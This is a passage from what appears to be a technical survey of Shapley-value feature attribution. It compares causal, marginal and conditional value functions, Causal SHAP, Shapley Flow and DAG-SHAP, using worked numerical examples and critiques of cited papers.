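A user can still average over graphs, but if both the value function v and the distribution over orderings w depend on the graph, the average has to be taken over the credits computed under each graph. For the simpler model 2x₂, the causes-first credits are (4, 2) under one graph and (0, 6) under the other, so they average to (2, 4) if the graphs are equally likely. Averaging v and w separately first would give v({1}) = 2 and equal weights on the two orderings, which produce the wrong credits, (1, 5). If w is the same for every graph, averaging v gives the right result because the credits are linear in v.

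### Learning the graph from data

*Causal SHAP* replaces the user's judgment with a graph learned by the PC algorithm. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link if the two are independent, either outright or once some other variables are known. It then turns some of the remaining links into arrows. A second method, IDA, uses linear regression to estimate the strength of each effect.

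The credits start from Shapley values with an interventional value function and equal weights. For each feature i, the method multiplies the effects along every path from i to the real outcome and adds up the paths to get a total effect W_i. It then multiplies the feature's Shapley value by

γ_i = |W_i| / Σ_j |W_j|,

and finally rescales all the credits by a common factor to restore the correct total.

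The paper claims that the result keeps three properties of standard Shapley explanations: the credits sum to the correct total, a feature with no path to the outcome gets zero, and the method is consistent. Consistency means that a feature's credit cannot fall if its contribution to every coalition stays the same or rises. The consistency proof covers only the credits before rescaling, and the paper says it is easy to see that the property also holds afterward.

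Suppose two independent features have γ₁ = 3/4 and γ₂ = 1/4. In model A, each feature always contributes 4. In model B, the first still contributes 4, but the second contributes 8.

| Model | Shapley values | After multiplying by γ | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (6, 2) |
| B | (4, 8) | (3, 2) | (7.2, 4.8) |

The first feature contributes 4 in both models, so consistency requires that it receive the same credit in both, but it receives 6 in model A and 7.2 in model B. If it contributed 4.4 in model A, its credit there would be only about 6.4. It would then contribute more in model A than in model B but receive less credit.

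Linearity fails as well. Model B is the sum of model A and a model in which only the second feature contributes, by 4. Those two models have credits (6, 2) and (0, 4), so linearity would give model B (6, 6), but it gets (7.2, 4.8). Symmetry fails in model A, where the features are interchangeable but get 6 and 2. The null-player property still holds and the credits still add up to the correct total, provided that they don't add up to zero before rescaling.

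The rescaling can also reverse signs. If the contributions are 4 and −6, multiplying each by its γ gives 3 and −1.5. These add up to 1.5 but should add up to −2, so the method multiplies both by −4/3. The feature that raises the prediction by 4 ends up with a credit of −4.

These credits are not random-order values, so the limits from the admissible orderings do not apply to them. In model A, every ordering gives (4, 4), so no choice of w can produce (6, 2).

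The experiments give limited support. In one artificial dataset, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also lead people to drink more coffee, which has no effect on the risk. *Causal SHAP* correctly gave coffee zero credit as a cause of cancer. But Kernel SHAP, a standard method that treats features as independent, gave coffee a credit of 1.95, which suggests that the prediction model did use coffee and that the zero hides this part of how the model works.

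*Causal SHAP* tests its method on two medical datasets by revealing features to a model in order of their credit and measuring how well the model's predictions separate the classes. For irritable bowel syndrome, its method scored 0.8594 and a method based on conditional values scored 0.8589, with a standard deviation of more than 0.02 across five runs. For colorectal cancer, its method scored 0.6271 and Kernel SHAP scored 0.6263. These differences are too small to favor any method, and a method can score well on this test by ranking useful predictors first, whether or not they are causes.

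Even a perfect version of the PC algorithm often cannot determine the direction of an arrow, because independence tests cannot distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences, which are called Markov equivalent. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) notes that this problem always arises for two variables without a time order. Season and temperature are correlated whichever arrow is right, and we rule one out using our knowledge of the weather. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) warns that if a program has to choose a direction anyway, its choice will vary from one random sample to another.

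Some methods infer the direction of the arrows by making further assumptions. Bucur mentions a study of tunnel-boring machines that computed causal Shapley values from a graph learned by DirectLiNGAM, which assumes linear effects and noise that is not normally distributed. If those assumptions are wrong, some arrows in the learned graph may be wrong too.

Roos, Gerwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data*, instead learn the whole class of equivalent graphs and report a list of causal Shapley values for the graphs in it. They save computation where several graphs imply the same effects of an intervention. For the model x₁ + 2x₂ on the warm day, with no knowledge of the weather, the list would contain (6, 4) and (2.5, 7.5), showing that the data don't determine which feature matters more.

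The list is complete only if the learned class contains the true graph. If a hidden variable caused both season and temperature, the correct credits would be (4, 6), which are not on the list. The PC algorithm assumes that there are no such variables and that effects do not cancel, an assumption called faithfulness. Teh, Sadeghi and Soo (2025), in *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence*, stress that such assumptions are untestable, and therefore look for causal effects that can be identified from several candidate classes together. Roos and colleagues found that in most settings, even when their program learned the wrong class, its values were on average closer to the true causal values than marginal or conditional values were. This does not guarantee that the values in any particular explanation are closer.

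For causes-first weights, the limits on the credits can be computed from a set of plausible orderings, without a graph. *Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings* (2023) builds such a set by keeping every ordering that the data do not reject at a chosen significance level. In one of its examples, many orderings with different causal implications remained, though all of them placed a variable called Utilities first. A user could take a feature's smallest and largest contributions over such a set. This range would usually be narrower than the range over all orderings, but it would depend on the statistical model behind the test.

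## Credit for causal links instead of features

All the methods so far divide the prediction among features, so a cause and its effects must share the same credit. When the model 2x₂ predicts 6 on the warm day, the methods disagree about whether 4 of those units belong to season, to temperature or to both. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) avoids this problem by giving credit to the arrows of the causal graph. The arrow from season to temperature can then carry 4 units and the arrow from temperature to the prediction 6, because those 6 units include the 4 that came from season.

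### The explanation boundary

Shapley Flow adds the prediction to the graph as a final node, with an arrow from every feature the model uses. An **explanation boundary** is a cut that divides the nodes into an input side, which contains every node without causes, and a model side, which contains the prediction. The credits on the arrows that cross the cut must add up to the change in the prediction.

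Temperature also depends on things other than season. Wang and colleagues represent such influences by attaching a noise node to each feature. We can call temperature's noise node "unusual warmth". It equals 1 on the warm day, when the temperature is 3 and the usual value is 2. Compared with a day on which everything is 0, the arrows carry these credits:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Season → temperature | 4 |
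| Unusual warmth → temperature | 2 |
| Temperature → prediction | 6 |
| Season → prediction | 0 |

If the cut is just before the prediction, it crosses the last two arrows and gives the marginal credits, 0 and 6. If the cut is just after season and unusual warmth, it gives the causes-first credits, 4 and 2. The two methods differ in whether they treat the process that produces the temperature as part of the model.

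Heskes and colleagues prefer the even split, (2, 4), for bike rentals, but it doesn't match any cut in this graph. Wang and colleagues have to draw a different graph to represent conditional Shapley values as a cut. In that graph, each feature influences imputed versions of all the features.

### Season, rain, sprinkler and wet pavement

Their main example comes from Pearl. The season influences the rain and the sprinkler, which both wet the pavement. A model estimates the probability that the pavement is slippery from only the sprinkler and the wetness of the pavement.

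Suppose we compare a summer day with a spring day, using invented numbers. Summer turns the sprinkler on, which adds 3 units of water to the pavement, and reduces the rain, leaving 1 unit less. The model adds 10 percentage points for a running sprinkler and 10 for each unit of water, so its prediction rises by 30 points. The three feature-based methods divide the 30 points as follows.

| Feature | Marginal | Causes first | Causal, equal weights |
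|---|---|---|---|
| Season | 0 | 30 | 11.7 |
| Rain | 0 | 0 | −3.3 |
| Sprinkler | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Wet pavement | 20 | 0 | 6.7 |

Marginal values give season no credit, although changing the season would change everything else. Turning off the sprinkler would lower the prediction by 40 points, but causes-first values give it no credit. Causal values with equal weights give credit to both, but season's share depends on how many of its effects the dataset includes.

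Shapley Flow gives these credits:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Season → sprinkler | 40 |
| Season → rain | −10 |
| Sprinkler → wet pavement | 30 |
| Rain → wet pavement | −10 |
| Sprinkler → prediction | 10 |
| Wet pavement → prediction | 20 |

Every node between the season and the prediction passes on as much credit as it receives. The sprinkler receives 40 and sends 30 to the pavement and 10 directly to the prediction. A cut just before the pavement gives the sprinkler 40 and the rain −10. The rain's credit is negative because the drier weather made the pavement less slippery, an effect that neither the marginal nor the causes-first values show.

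### Messages and histories

The credits are easy to find in this example because all the effects add up. When effects interact, the order matters again.

Wang and colleagues treat each arrow as a channel that sends a cause's current value to its effect as a message. Until the message arrives, the effect uses the cause's value from a background case, such as the spring day. A **history** is a list of messages in order of arrival. Every value is at its background level before the first message and at its level in the case being explained after the last.

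Removing one link at a time is not enough to assign credit. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and both inputs change from 0 to 1. Removing the link from either input to the output leaves the output at 1, so this test would give both links zero credit. Averaging over the two orders in which the links can transmit the changes gives each link a credit of 1/2. The example also limits a benefit that Wang and colleagues claim for their method, which is that users can learn from it what would happen if a causal link broke. Breaking either link alone would have no effect, even though each has a credit of 1/2.

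The method uses only some of the possible histories. It requires **boundary consistency**, which means that an arrow crossing two different cuts must get the same credit under both. Otherwise, drawing the later part of the graph in more detail could change the credits of earlier arrows, even though the model's behavior stayed the same.

For example, suppose arrow *d* leads to a node with outgoing arrows *b* and *c*, while arrow *a* starts elsewhere. Since *d* must come before *b* and *c*, there are eight histories. In four of them, *a* comes first or last. In the other four, *a* interrupts the sequence by coming after *d* but before at least one of *b* and *c*. If the cut places that node inside the model, only *a* and *d* are visible, and such an interruption cannot be distinguished from an ordinary order. A payoff that depends on the interruption could then give *a* credit under one cut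 and none under the other.

Shapley Flow therefore keeps only the four uninterrupted histories. In general, it uses depth-first histories, in which each message reaches the prediction before an unrelated message starts. Each node can use its outgoing arrows in any order, and the method gives all the resulting histories equal weight. Whenever a message reaches the prediction, every arrow on its path gets credit for the resulting change in the prediction.

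Wang and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that satisfies boundary consistency, efficiency, linearity and a null-player axiom for arrows. They don't need a symmetry axiom, but their efficiency axiom defines the total as an equally weighted average over the permitted histories, so the equal weights are assumed, as they were in the axioms for the precedence value.

### The distribution behind the arrows

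A bike model that multiplies season by temperature shows how much still depends on this distribution. It predicts 12 on the warm day and 0 on the background day. Season has two paths to the prediction, one direct and one through temperature, and unusual warmth has one. These paths allow four depth-first histories.

| Order of arrival | Season, through temperature | Season, direct | Unusual warmth |
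|---|---|---|---|
| Season through temperature, season direct, warmth | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Season direct, season through temperature, warmth | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Warmth, season through temperature, season direct | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Warmth, season direct, season through temperature | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Season's two paths carry a total credit of 10, and unusual warmth carries 2. With the same background, causes-first values would be 8 for season and 4 for temperature, because season would always come first. Shapley Flow treats unusual warmth as a separate cause that may come before season. The cut after the sources therefore matches causes-first values only if the noise nodes count as features, or if season and unusual warmth do not interact.

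The match with marginal values also holds only for some models. In this example, the two arrows into the prediction get 6 each, the same as the marginal values. If the model multiplied season by the square of temperature, the arrows would get 14 and 22, but the marginal values would be 18 each.

Singal and Michailidis (2024) propose a different rule in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*. It first divides the total among the nodes without causes, then divides each node's credit among its outgoing arrows, using a Shapley value at every step. They prove that it is the only rule that satisfies a different set of axioms: conservation of flow, symmetry, linearity and zero credit for redundant arrows.

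The two rules agree when all effects are linear but can differ otherwise. Suppose the season and a heat wave each raise the temperature by 1, from 0 to 2 in total. Two thermometers report the temperature to a model that multiplies the first reading by the square of the second, so the prediction rises from 0 to 8. Shapley Flow gives the arrow to the first thermometer 3 and the arrow to the second 5, while the rule of Singal and Michailidis gives each 4. In Shapley Flow, both thermometers already read 1 when the second increase arrives. Under the other rule, an inactive arrow keeps transmitting 0, so activating only one arrow leaves the prediction at 0.

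### Tests and requirements

Wang and colleagues first tested their method on linear systems, where the correct direct and indirect effects are known. Shapley Flow made no errors on 1,000 test cases from each dataset. Marginal values were correct only for direct effects, and causes-first values had errors in both. But every order gives the same result in a linear system, so this test cannot show whether depth-first histories are the right ones.

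Shapley Flow was also applied to a survival model trained on health data from 9,932 people. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old, age raised the predicted risk by 0.10 on the model's scale under marginal values and by 0.16 under causes-first values. Conditional values gave age −0.26, as if being older were protective. The person's magnesium level was typical of somebody older than 40, so once that level was known, learning that the person was 40 lowered the expected risk. Shapley Flow also showed that age affected the prediction partly through blood pressure.

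These explanations require a complete causal graph and a function for every node to compute how each message changes later values. Causes-first values can use a single rule, such as putting genes before disease. Wang and colleagues leave open how to handle partial graphs, and they call their own health graph an oversimplification.

The credits also depend on the background case. If we compare the warm day with a cool day in the same season, when the temperature was 1, the prediction of the model 2x₂ rises from 2 to 6. Because the season is the same, unusual warmth gets all 4 units of credit and season gets none. Averaging over many background cases makes the credits less dependent on any one case, but someone still has to choose the population those cases come from.

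Converting the credits on arrows back into credits for features brings back the original problem. Wang and colleagues suggest adding up the credits on each feature's outgoing arrows. On the warm day, compared with the average day, this gives season 4 and temperature 6, a total of 10 for a prediction of 6. The credits on the arrows across any one cut add up to the correct total, but a user who wants a single list of feature credits has to choose a cut.

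### Fixing one arrow at a time

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* proposes DAG-SHAP, whose feature credits add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It uses edge interventions, which fix the value that a cause sends along one arrow without changing what it sends along the others. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) describes how this lets a treatment take one value for its direct effect on an outcome and another for its effect on an intermediate variable. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) notes that setting a whole feature is a special case of an edge intervention.

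DAG-SHAP fixes the arrows one at a time and draws everything else from its usual distribution, so it needs neither a single background case nor noise nodes. It gives equal weight to every ordering in which an arrow comes after all the arrows leading into its cause. A feature's credit is the sum of the credit given to its outgoing arrows. On the warm day, season gets 4 and temperature gets 2, the same as with causes-first values. With two features, these methods can differ only when the features interact inside the model.

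The argument for DAG-SHAP is that when causes always come first, a cause can never get credit for an effect it produces jointly with its own descendant. Suppose X₂ is X₁ times a random number between 0 and 1, the model multiplies X₁ by X₂, and both features change from 0 to 1. Putting causes first gives each feature 1/2. DAG-SHAP gives X₁ 2/3 and X₂ 1/3, because in one of its three orderings X₁'s direct arrow comes last and gets credit for the whole change. The paper calls the equal division incorrect because X₁ is evidently more important, but this relies on intuition about the answer the paper is trying to justify.

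The paper also objects that Shapley Flow gives intermediate features no contribution of their own, and excludes the method from its experiments for this reason. Shapley Flow's noise nodes are meant to represent those contributions, so the comparison would have been useful.

The experiments measured each method's average distance from benchmark credits. These are the results for neural networks; the scales differ between datasets.

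| Method | Artificial data | Census income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal, equal weights | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Causes first | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

The benchmark's construction largely guarantees the small errors. The researchers split features into copies with one outgoing arrow each, computed causes-first values for the copies and added them up. Ordering these copies is the same as ordering the arrows, and for the artificial data, both procedures average over the same 4,480 orderings. The small errors show that the program approximates its own definition well, but they are not evidence that this definition is better than the others.

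DAG-SHAP also violates boundary consistency. Suppose a bike model multiplies advertising, which is 3, by a copy of the season column, which is 4, and predicts 12. Season and advertising are independent and average 0. The arrow from season to the copy must come before the arrow from the copy to the prediction, so season's arrow follows advertising's in only one of three orderings. Season gets 4 and advertising 8. If the model uses a copy of the copy instead, season gets 3 and advertising 9, although nothing about the bikes or the weather has changed. This is the same problem as with irrelevant descendants, but with arrows instead of features. Shapley Flow, with 0 as the background for both, gives season and advertising 6 each however many copies lie in between.

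## Which question each choice answers

Every method so far, whether it credits features or arrows, averages contributions, and each contribution is the difference between two expected predictions. On the warm day, with the model 2x₂, season's conditional contribution is 4 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. Both numbers are correct, because learning the season raises the expected prediction by 4 for somebody who knows nothing about the day and doesn't change it for somebody who already knows the temperature.

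The distribution w determines how much each comparison counts. Frye and colleagues explain that if feature i always precedes feature j, then i's credit measures its effect while j is unknown, and j's credit measures its effect once i is known. Equal weights average the two comparisons, so season's credit of 2 is halfway between the correct answers to two different questions.

The axioms cannot settle which comparisons matter. Only symmetry restricts w, and it appeals only to people who already agree that features with the same role in v deserve equal credit. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. But choosing axioms doesn't determine v. Marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values all satisfy Shapley's four axioms and still differ, so the user also has to decide what the explanation is about.

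### The model or the world

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal value function because changing a program's season input leaves its temperature input unchanged. Using this function requires no knowledge of how season and temperature are related in the real world.

The conditional function, by contrast, can give credit to an input that the program doesn't use. This doesn't violate the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to v, not to the model f. Season can change v because it carries information about temperature, even if it doesn't appear in the formula for f. Janzing and colleagues argue that people who ask about an algorithm care about f.

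Chen and colleagues tested the two functions on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each function. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

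The test favors marginal credits by construction. In a linear model, a feature's marginal credit is β(x − μ), where β is its coefficient and μ its average, which is how much the output falls when the feature moves to its average. The test also changes each feature while holding the others fixed. A real applicant who finds a better-paid job may also borrow less and pay bills on time, and all of these changes would affect the model's output.

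A more serious problem is that the marginal function relies on impossible cases. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) cites researchers who built models that discriminate against real people but hide it by behaving differently on the artificial cases that explanation software uses. A program's behavior on impossible inputs is still part of how it works, which is a good defense of the marginal function for someone testing the software, but not for an applicant who wants to understand a decision.

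Heskes and colleagues want to explain predictions in terms of the actual season and temperature rather than the numbers in two input fields. Suppose the warm day had been just as warm for its season, but the season had been 0 instead of 4. The temperature would have been 1, and the prediction would have been 2 instead of 6. Changing only the season field to 0 leaves the prediction at 6. Someone planning for the winter needs the first comparison. Heskes and colleagues also object that marginal values ignore root causes such as genetic markers, which may affect a prediction only through other features.

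A drawback of their approach is that the explanation depends on facts outside the model. The same program can get different explanations in two cities with different weather, and a mistake in the causal graph can produce wrong credits even if the program is fully known. An engineer who sees a large credit for season might search the code for a season term that does not exist. Dividing credits into direct and indirect effects helps, since it shows that season's credit is entirely indirect. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) uses another decomposition to unify the marginal and conditional values.

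The conditional function is also useful, for example for choosing genes to test in a laboratory, where the particular model doesn't matter. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional credits recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal credits did, because they also credited genes that the lasso had dropped. But conditional credits cannot distinguish a gene that affects the response from one that is merely correlated with it.

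*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of value function controversial. Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify the intervention, because Janzing and colleagues consider changing a number in a program, while Heskes and colleagues consider changing something in the world.

### Matching the choices to the question

The table lists a suitable value function and set of orderings for six common questions.

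| Question | Value function | Orderings |
|---|---|---|
| How does the algorithm use its inputs? | Marginal | All, with equal weights |
| What does each new piece of information add? | Conditional | The order in which the information arrives |
| What would intervening on a feature do to the prediction? | Interventional | One chosen comparison, or all orderings equally if the credits must add up |
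| Which root cause should get the credit? | Interventional, or conditional if there are no hidden common causes | Causes first |
| Does a sensitive attribute matter beyond the permitted routes? | Interventional | Resolving variables, then the attribute, then the rest |
| What drives the real outcome? | Interventional, with the outcome in place of the prediction | All equally, or causes first for root causes |

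When the question is about the algorithm, there is no reason to favor any ordering, because the algorithm receives all its inputs at once. For an additive model, the marginal contributions are the same in every ordering, so w makes no difference.

For a planned intervention, a single comparison is usually more useful than an average over orderings. The ordering should start with the features that the intervention leaves alone, followed by the feature it changes and then that feature's effects. If a loan applicant asks about income, for example, age should come before income and savings after it. Since each feature needs its own ordering, the answers generally do not add up to the prediction.

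A credit also does not show which way to change a feature, because it compares a person's prediction with the average, not with what they would get after a change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0. A person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so the feature's credit is 2. This person might conclude that raising x would raise the prediction further, but any change in x would lower it. A single feature has only one ordering, so the choice of w does not cause this problem.

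Finding root causes requires distinguishing what a feature added from what it only passed on. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with delayed trains in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three trains usually run on time, but today train A is 10 minutes late. Train B waits for A and loses another 5 minutes, and train C waits for B and is 15 minutes late. If B had been on time, C would have been too, but B itself added only 5 minutes. Putting causes first in the ordering credits A with 10 minutes of C's delay and B with 5. Weighting all orderings equally, with the interventional function, credits A with 5 and B with 10.

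The 2021 paper proposes another method, which treats the delay that each train adds as a player and averages over all orderings of these players. The causal knowledge enters through the choice of players instead of through w or v. This method gives no credit to a train that only passes on a delay, whereas causal Shapley values with equal weights give it half. The method divides the variation in C's delay over many days, not the delay on one day.

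It also requires a formula for how each variable depends on its causes and its own noise, and the data may fit several formulas. For example, an encrypted message can look like random noise to anyone without the key, so data on texts and encrypted messages alone would not reveal that the original text contributed to the encrypted one.

Even when the formulas are known, the right credit depends on which alternatives we consider. If B was right to wait, 10 of the 15 minutes are due to A. If A was too unimportant to wait for, one could blame B for all 15. Janzing and colleagues make a similar point about a bank's revenue. The driver of the money transporter could have stolen the money, so intervening on the driver's behavior could have a large effect. A discussion of what affects revenue would normally ignore this unless such thefts were reasonably likely.

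For a sensitive attribute, the interventional function avoids the problem in the admissions test, where knowing an applicant's department also revealed something about gender.

Questions about the real outcome need stronger assumptions, because a feature can help predict an outcome without causing it, as ice cream sales do with drownings. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies when changing one input and holding the others fixed reveals a direct cause of the real outcome. Its basic result assumes that the dataset contains all relevant variables, that no feature is an effect of the outcome, that the model has learned the true probabilities, and that faithfulness holds. Even then, the test finds only direct causes. It would miss season if season affected bike rentals only through temperature, so total effects still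 require something like do-Shapley values.

Hidden variables can cause the test to misidentify a feature as a cause. Suppose a dataset contains a thermometer's reading but not the true temperature. On random days the thermometer reads five degrees too high, and the dataset records which days. A good rental model would correct the reading on those days, so changing the fault indicator would change the prediction, although the fault has no effect on rentals. Cheng and colleagues show that one can detect this kind of mistake, because the fault on its own is independent of the number of rentals. This check can miss other mistakes caused by hidden variables.

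### What a zero means

Readers may take a credit of zero to mean that a feature does not matter. *Null importance* distinguishes several meanings of "does not matter": the model ignores the feature, the feature carries no information about the outcome, it adds no information once the other features are known, or intervening on it changes nothing.

The information a feature adds, the effect of changing it, and the model's use of it can differ even in simple cases. If X determines M and M determines Y, then X adds no information about Y once M is known, but changing X can still change Y. If a model averages two identical columns, either column is redundant for prediction, but the model uses both.

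Each value function guarantees a zero under a different condition:

| Value function | The credit must be zero if |
|---|---|
| Marginal | the model never uses the feature |
| Conditional | learning the feature never changes the expected prediction, whatever else is known |
| Interventional | setting the feature never changes the expected prediction, whatever else has been set |

These guarantees hold for every w, but the converse can fail, because a feature that matters can also get zero. For example, when causes come first, an effect that its cause fully determines gets no credit even if it is the only feature the model uses.

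When all orderings have equal weight, a feature's positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose a bike model predicts 1.5x₁ − x₁x₂, where season (x₁) and rainfall (x₂) are independent and both have mean 0. The model reflects leisure riders, who come out in summer but stay home when it rains. On a day with season 4 and rainfall 3, season raises the expected prediction by 6 if rainfall is unknown and lowers it by 6 if rainfall is known, so its Shapley value is zero under all three value functions. *Null importance* warns about such cancellation in causal Shapley values and notes that the work introducing them does not establish how often it occurs.

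Averaging over people can have the same effect. A treatment could raise the chance of recovery by 40 percentage points for half the patients and lower it by 40 points for the other half. Its average effect would be zero even though it directly affects every patient. Cheng and colleagues state that a feature is not a direct cause if changing it has an average effect of zero on the prediction, but their assumptions do not rule out cases like this one.

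*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature relevant to a prediction can get a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value. It concludes that Shapley values should be expected to mislead decision makers. How damaging this is depends on whether the paper's definition of relevance matches the user's question.

*Null importance* also discusses MinShap, which replaces a feature's average contribution with its smallest one. The method assumes that a feature that adds nothing to one coalition adds nothing to any larger one. Under that assumption, a value of zero means that the feature adds nothing once all the others are known. The assumption fails when features matter only in combination, and MinShap gave all such features a value of zero in simulations.

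In a fairness audit, the definition of fairness should determine what a zero Shapley value means. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute. Putting sex first in the ordering and using the conditional function checks a weaker version of this, since a zero for both sexes means only that their average predictions are equal. Counterfactual fairness, as *Null importance* defines it, requires predictions to keep the same distribution when an intervention changes the attribute, so an audit for it should use the interventional function. Equalized odds compares people with the same true outcome, and none of the choices in the table of questions tests for it.

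### Evidence from human judgment

Heskes and colleagues use psychology to decide between explanations. Based on norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986, they prefer to compare a December day with other December days.

However, norm theory seems to favor putting causes first over the equal weights that Heskes and colleagues prefer for bike rentals. Temperature's contribution after season compares the day with other December days. Equal weights also include temperature's contribution before season, which compares the day with the whole year. On the warm day, temperature's causal credit of 4 is halfway between 2, its effect relative to the season, and 6, its effect relative to the year. Half the weight therefore goes to the comparison with the whole year, which Heskes and colleagues consider counterintuitive.

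"Causal Shapley Values" supports weighting all feature orderings equally by citing the theory that people sample possible scenarios, which it traces to the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis's paper is a philosophical analysis of causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, not an experiment on human judgment. The argument also assumes that feature orderings can be treated as scenarios. Even if people sample scenarios, they may not consider all of them equally often.

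Heskes and colleagues take the idea of people's tendency to credit the root cause from a 1997 paper by psychologist Barbara Spellman. This tendency fits the causes-first orderings, at least for sequences like the train delays. It applies less clearly to season and temperature, which are not successive events. A common tendency can also be a bias, so an explanation that feels natural may not help people understand the model.

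Kumar and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton to question whether people divide credit at all. Either of two mutations gives a beetle longer wings, but only at certain temperatures. Lipton argues that temperature is the better explanation, even when we know which mutation the beetle has, because temperature is necessary and neither mutation is. Take as the baseline a beetle with neither mutation and without the right temperature. With equal weights on all feature orderings, temperature gets 2/3 of the credit and each mutation gets 1/6 if both mutations are present. If only one mutation is present, it gets as much credit as temperature, contrary to Lipton's preference.

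Studies of people using explanations provide more direct evidence. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of SHAP, the standard Shapley software, but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. A 2019 study found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Neither study compared orderings, so they do not show whether people would understand causes-first credits better. An experiment could test this by showing groups different credits for the same predictions, then asking them what the model would predict if the season or the temperature changed.

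### Does an average of contributions answer any question?

Kumar and colleagues accept that a single contribution has a clear meaning, but doubt that an average over all possible comparisons does. People who ask for an explanation usually have a particular contrast in mind. For example, someone who wants a different result needs to know the effect of a specific change, and that effect is at best one of the contributions in the average.

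Chen and colleagues reply to Kumar and colleagues that having two value functions is not a flaw, because each suits different applications. Their reply does not answer the objection to averaging, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the value function v.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem using a model that multiplies independent features with mean 0. In the earlier example of such a model, features with values of 4 and 3 each got a credit of 6. Raising the first by one unit would add 3 to the prediction and raising the second would add 4, so the equal credits do not help someone decide which feature to change.

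Averaging over orderings has a clear use when there is a real total to divide. For example, a data market has to pay its providers, and the average is one possible rule for setting the payments. But a prediction doesn't need to be divided among its features. Someone can learn what would happen if the temperature changed without deciding how much of the prediction to attribute to season.

The objection also weakens as w covers fewer orderings. With a single ordering, as in the EEG experiment, there is no averaging. When features come in ordered groups, only the division of credit within each group depends on averaging.

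Kumar and colleagues see it as a significant limitation that asymmetric values are sensitive to causal knowledge, but an explanation that answers a more specific question has to depend on that question's details. They also suggest that putting a cause before its exact copy keeps the copy from affecting the other features' credits. This is not generally true when the permitted orderings have equal weights, because the copy can change those credits in the same way as the irrelevant descendants discussed earlier.

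With only a few features, a user can report every contribution. With more features, readers need a summary, and the average is more informative alongside the smallest and largest contributions. In the example with season and rainfall, season's credit is zero, but its contributions range from −6 to 6.
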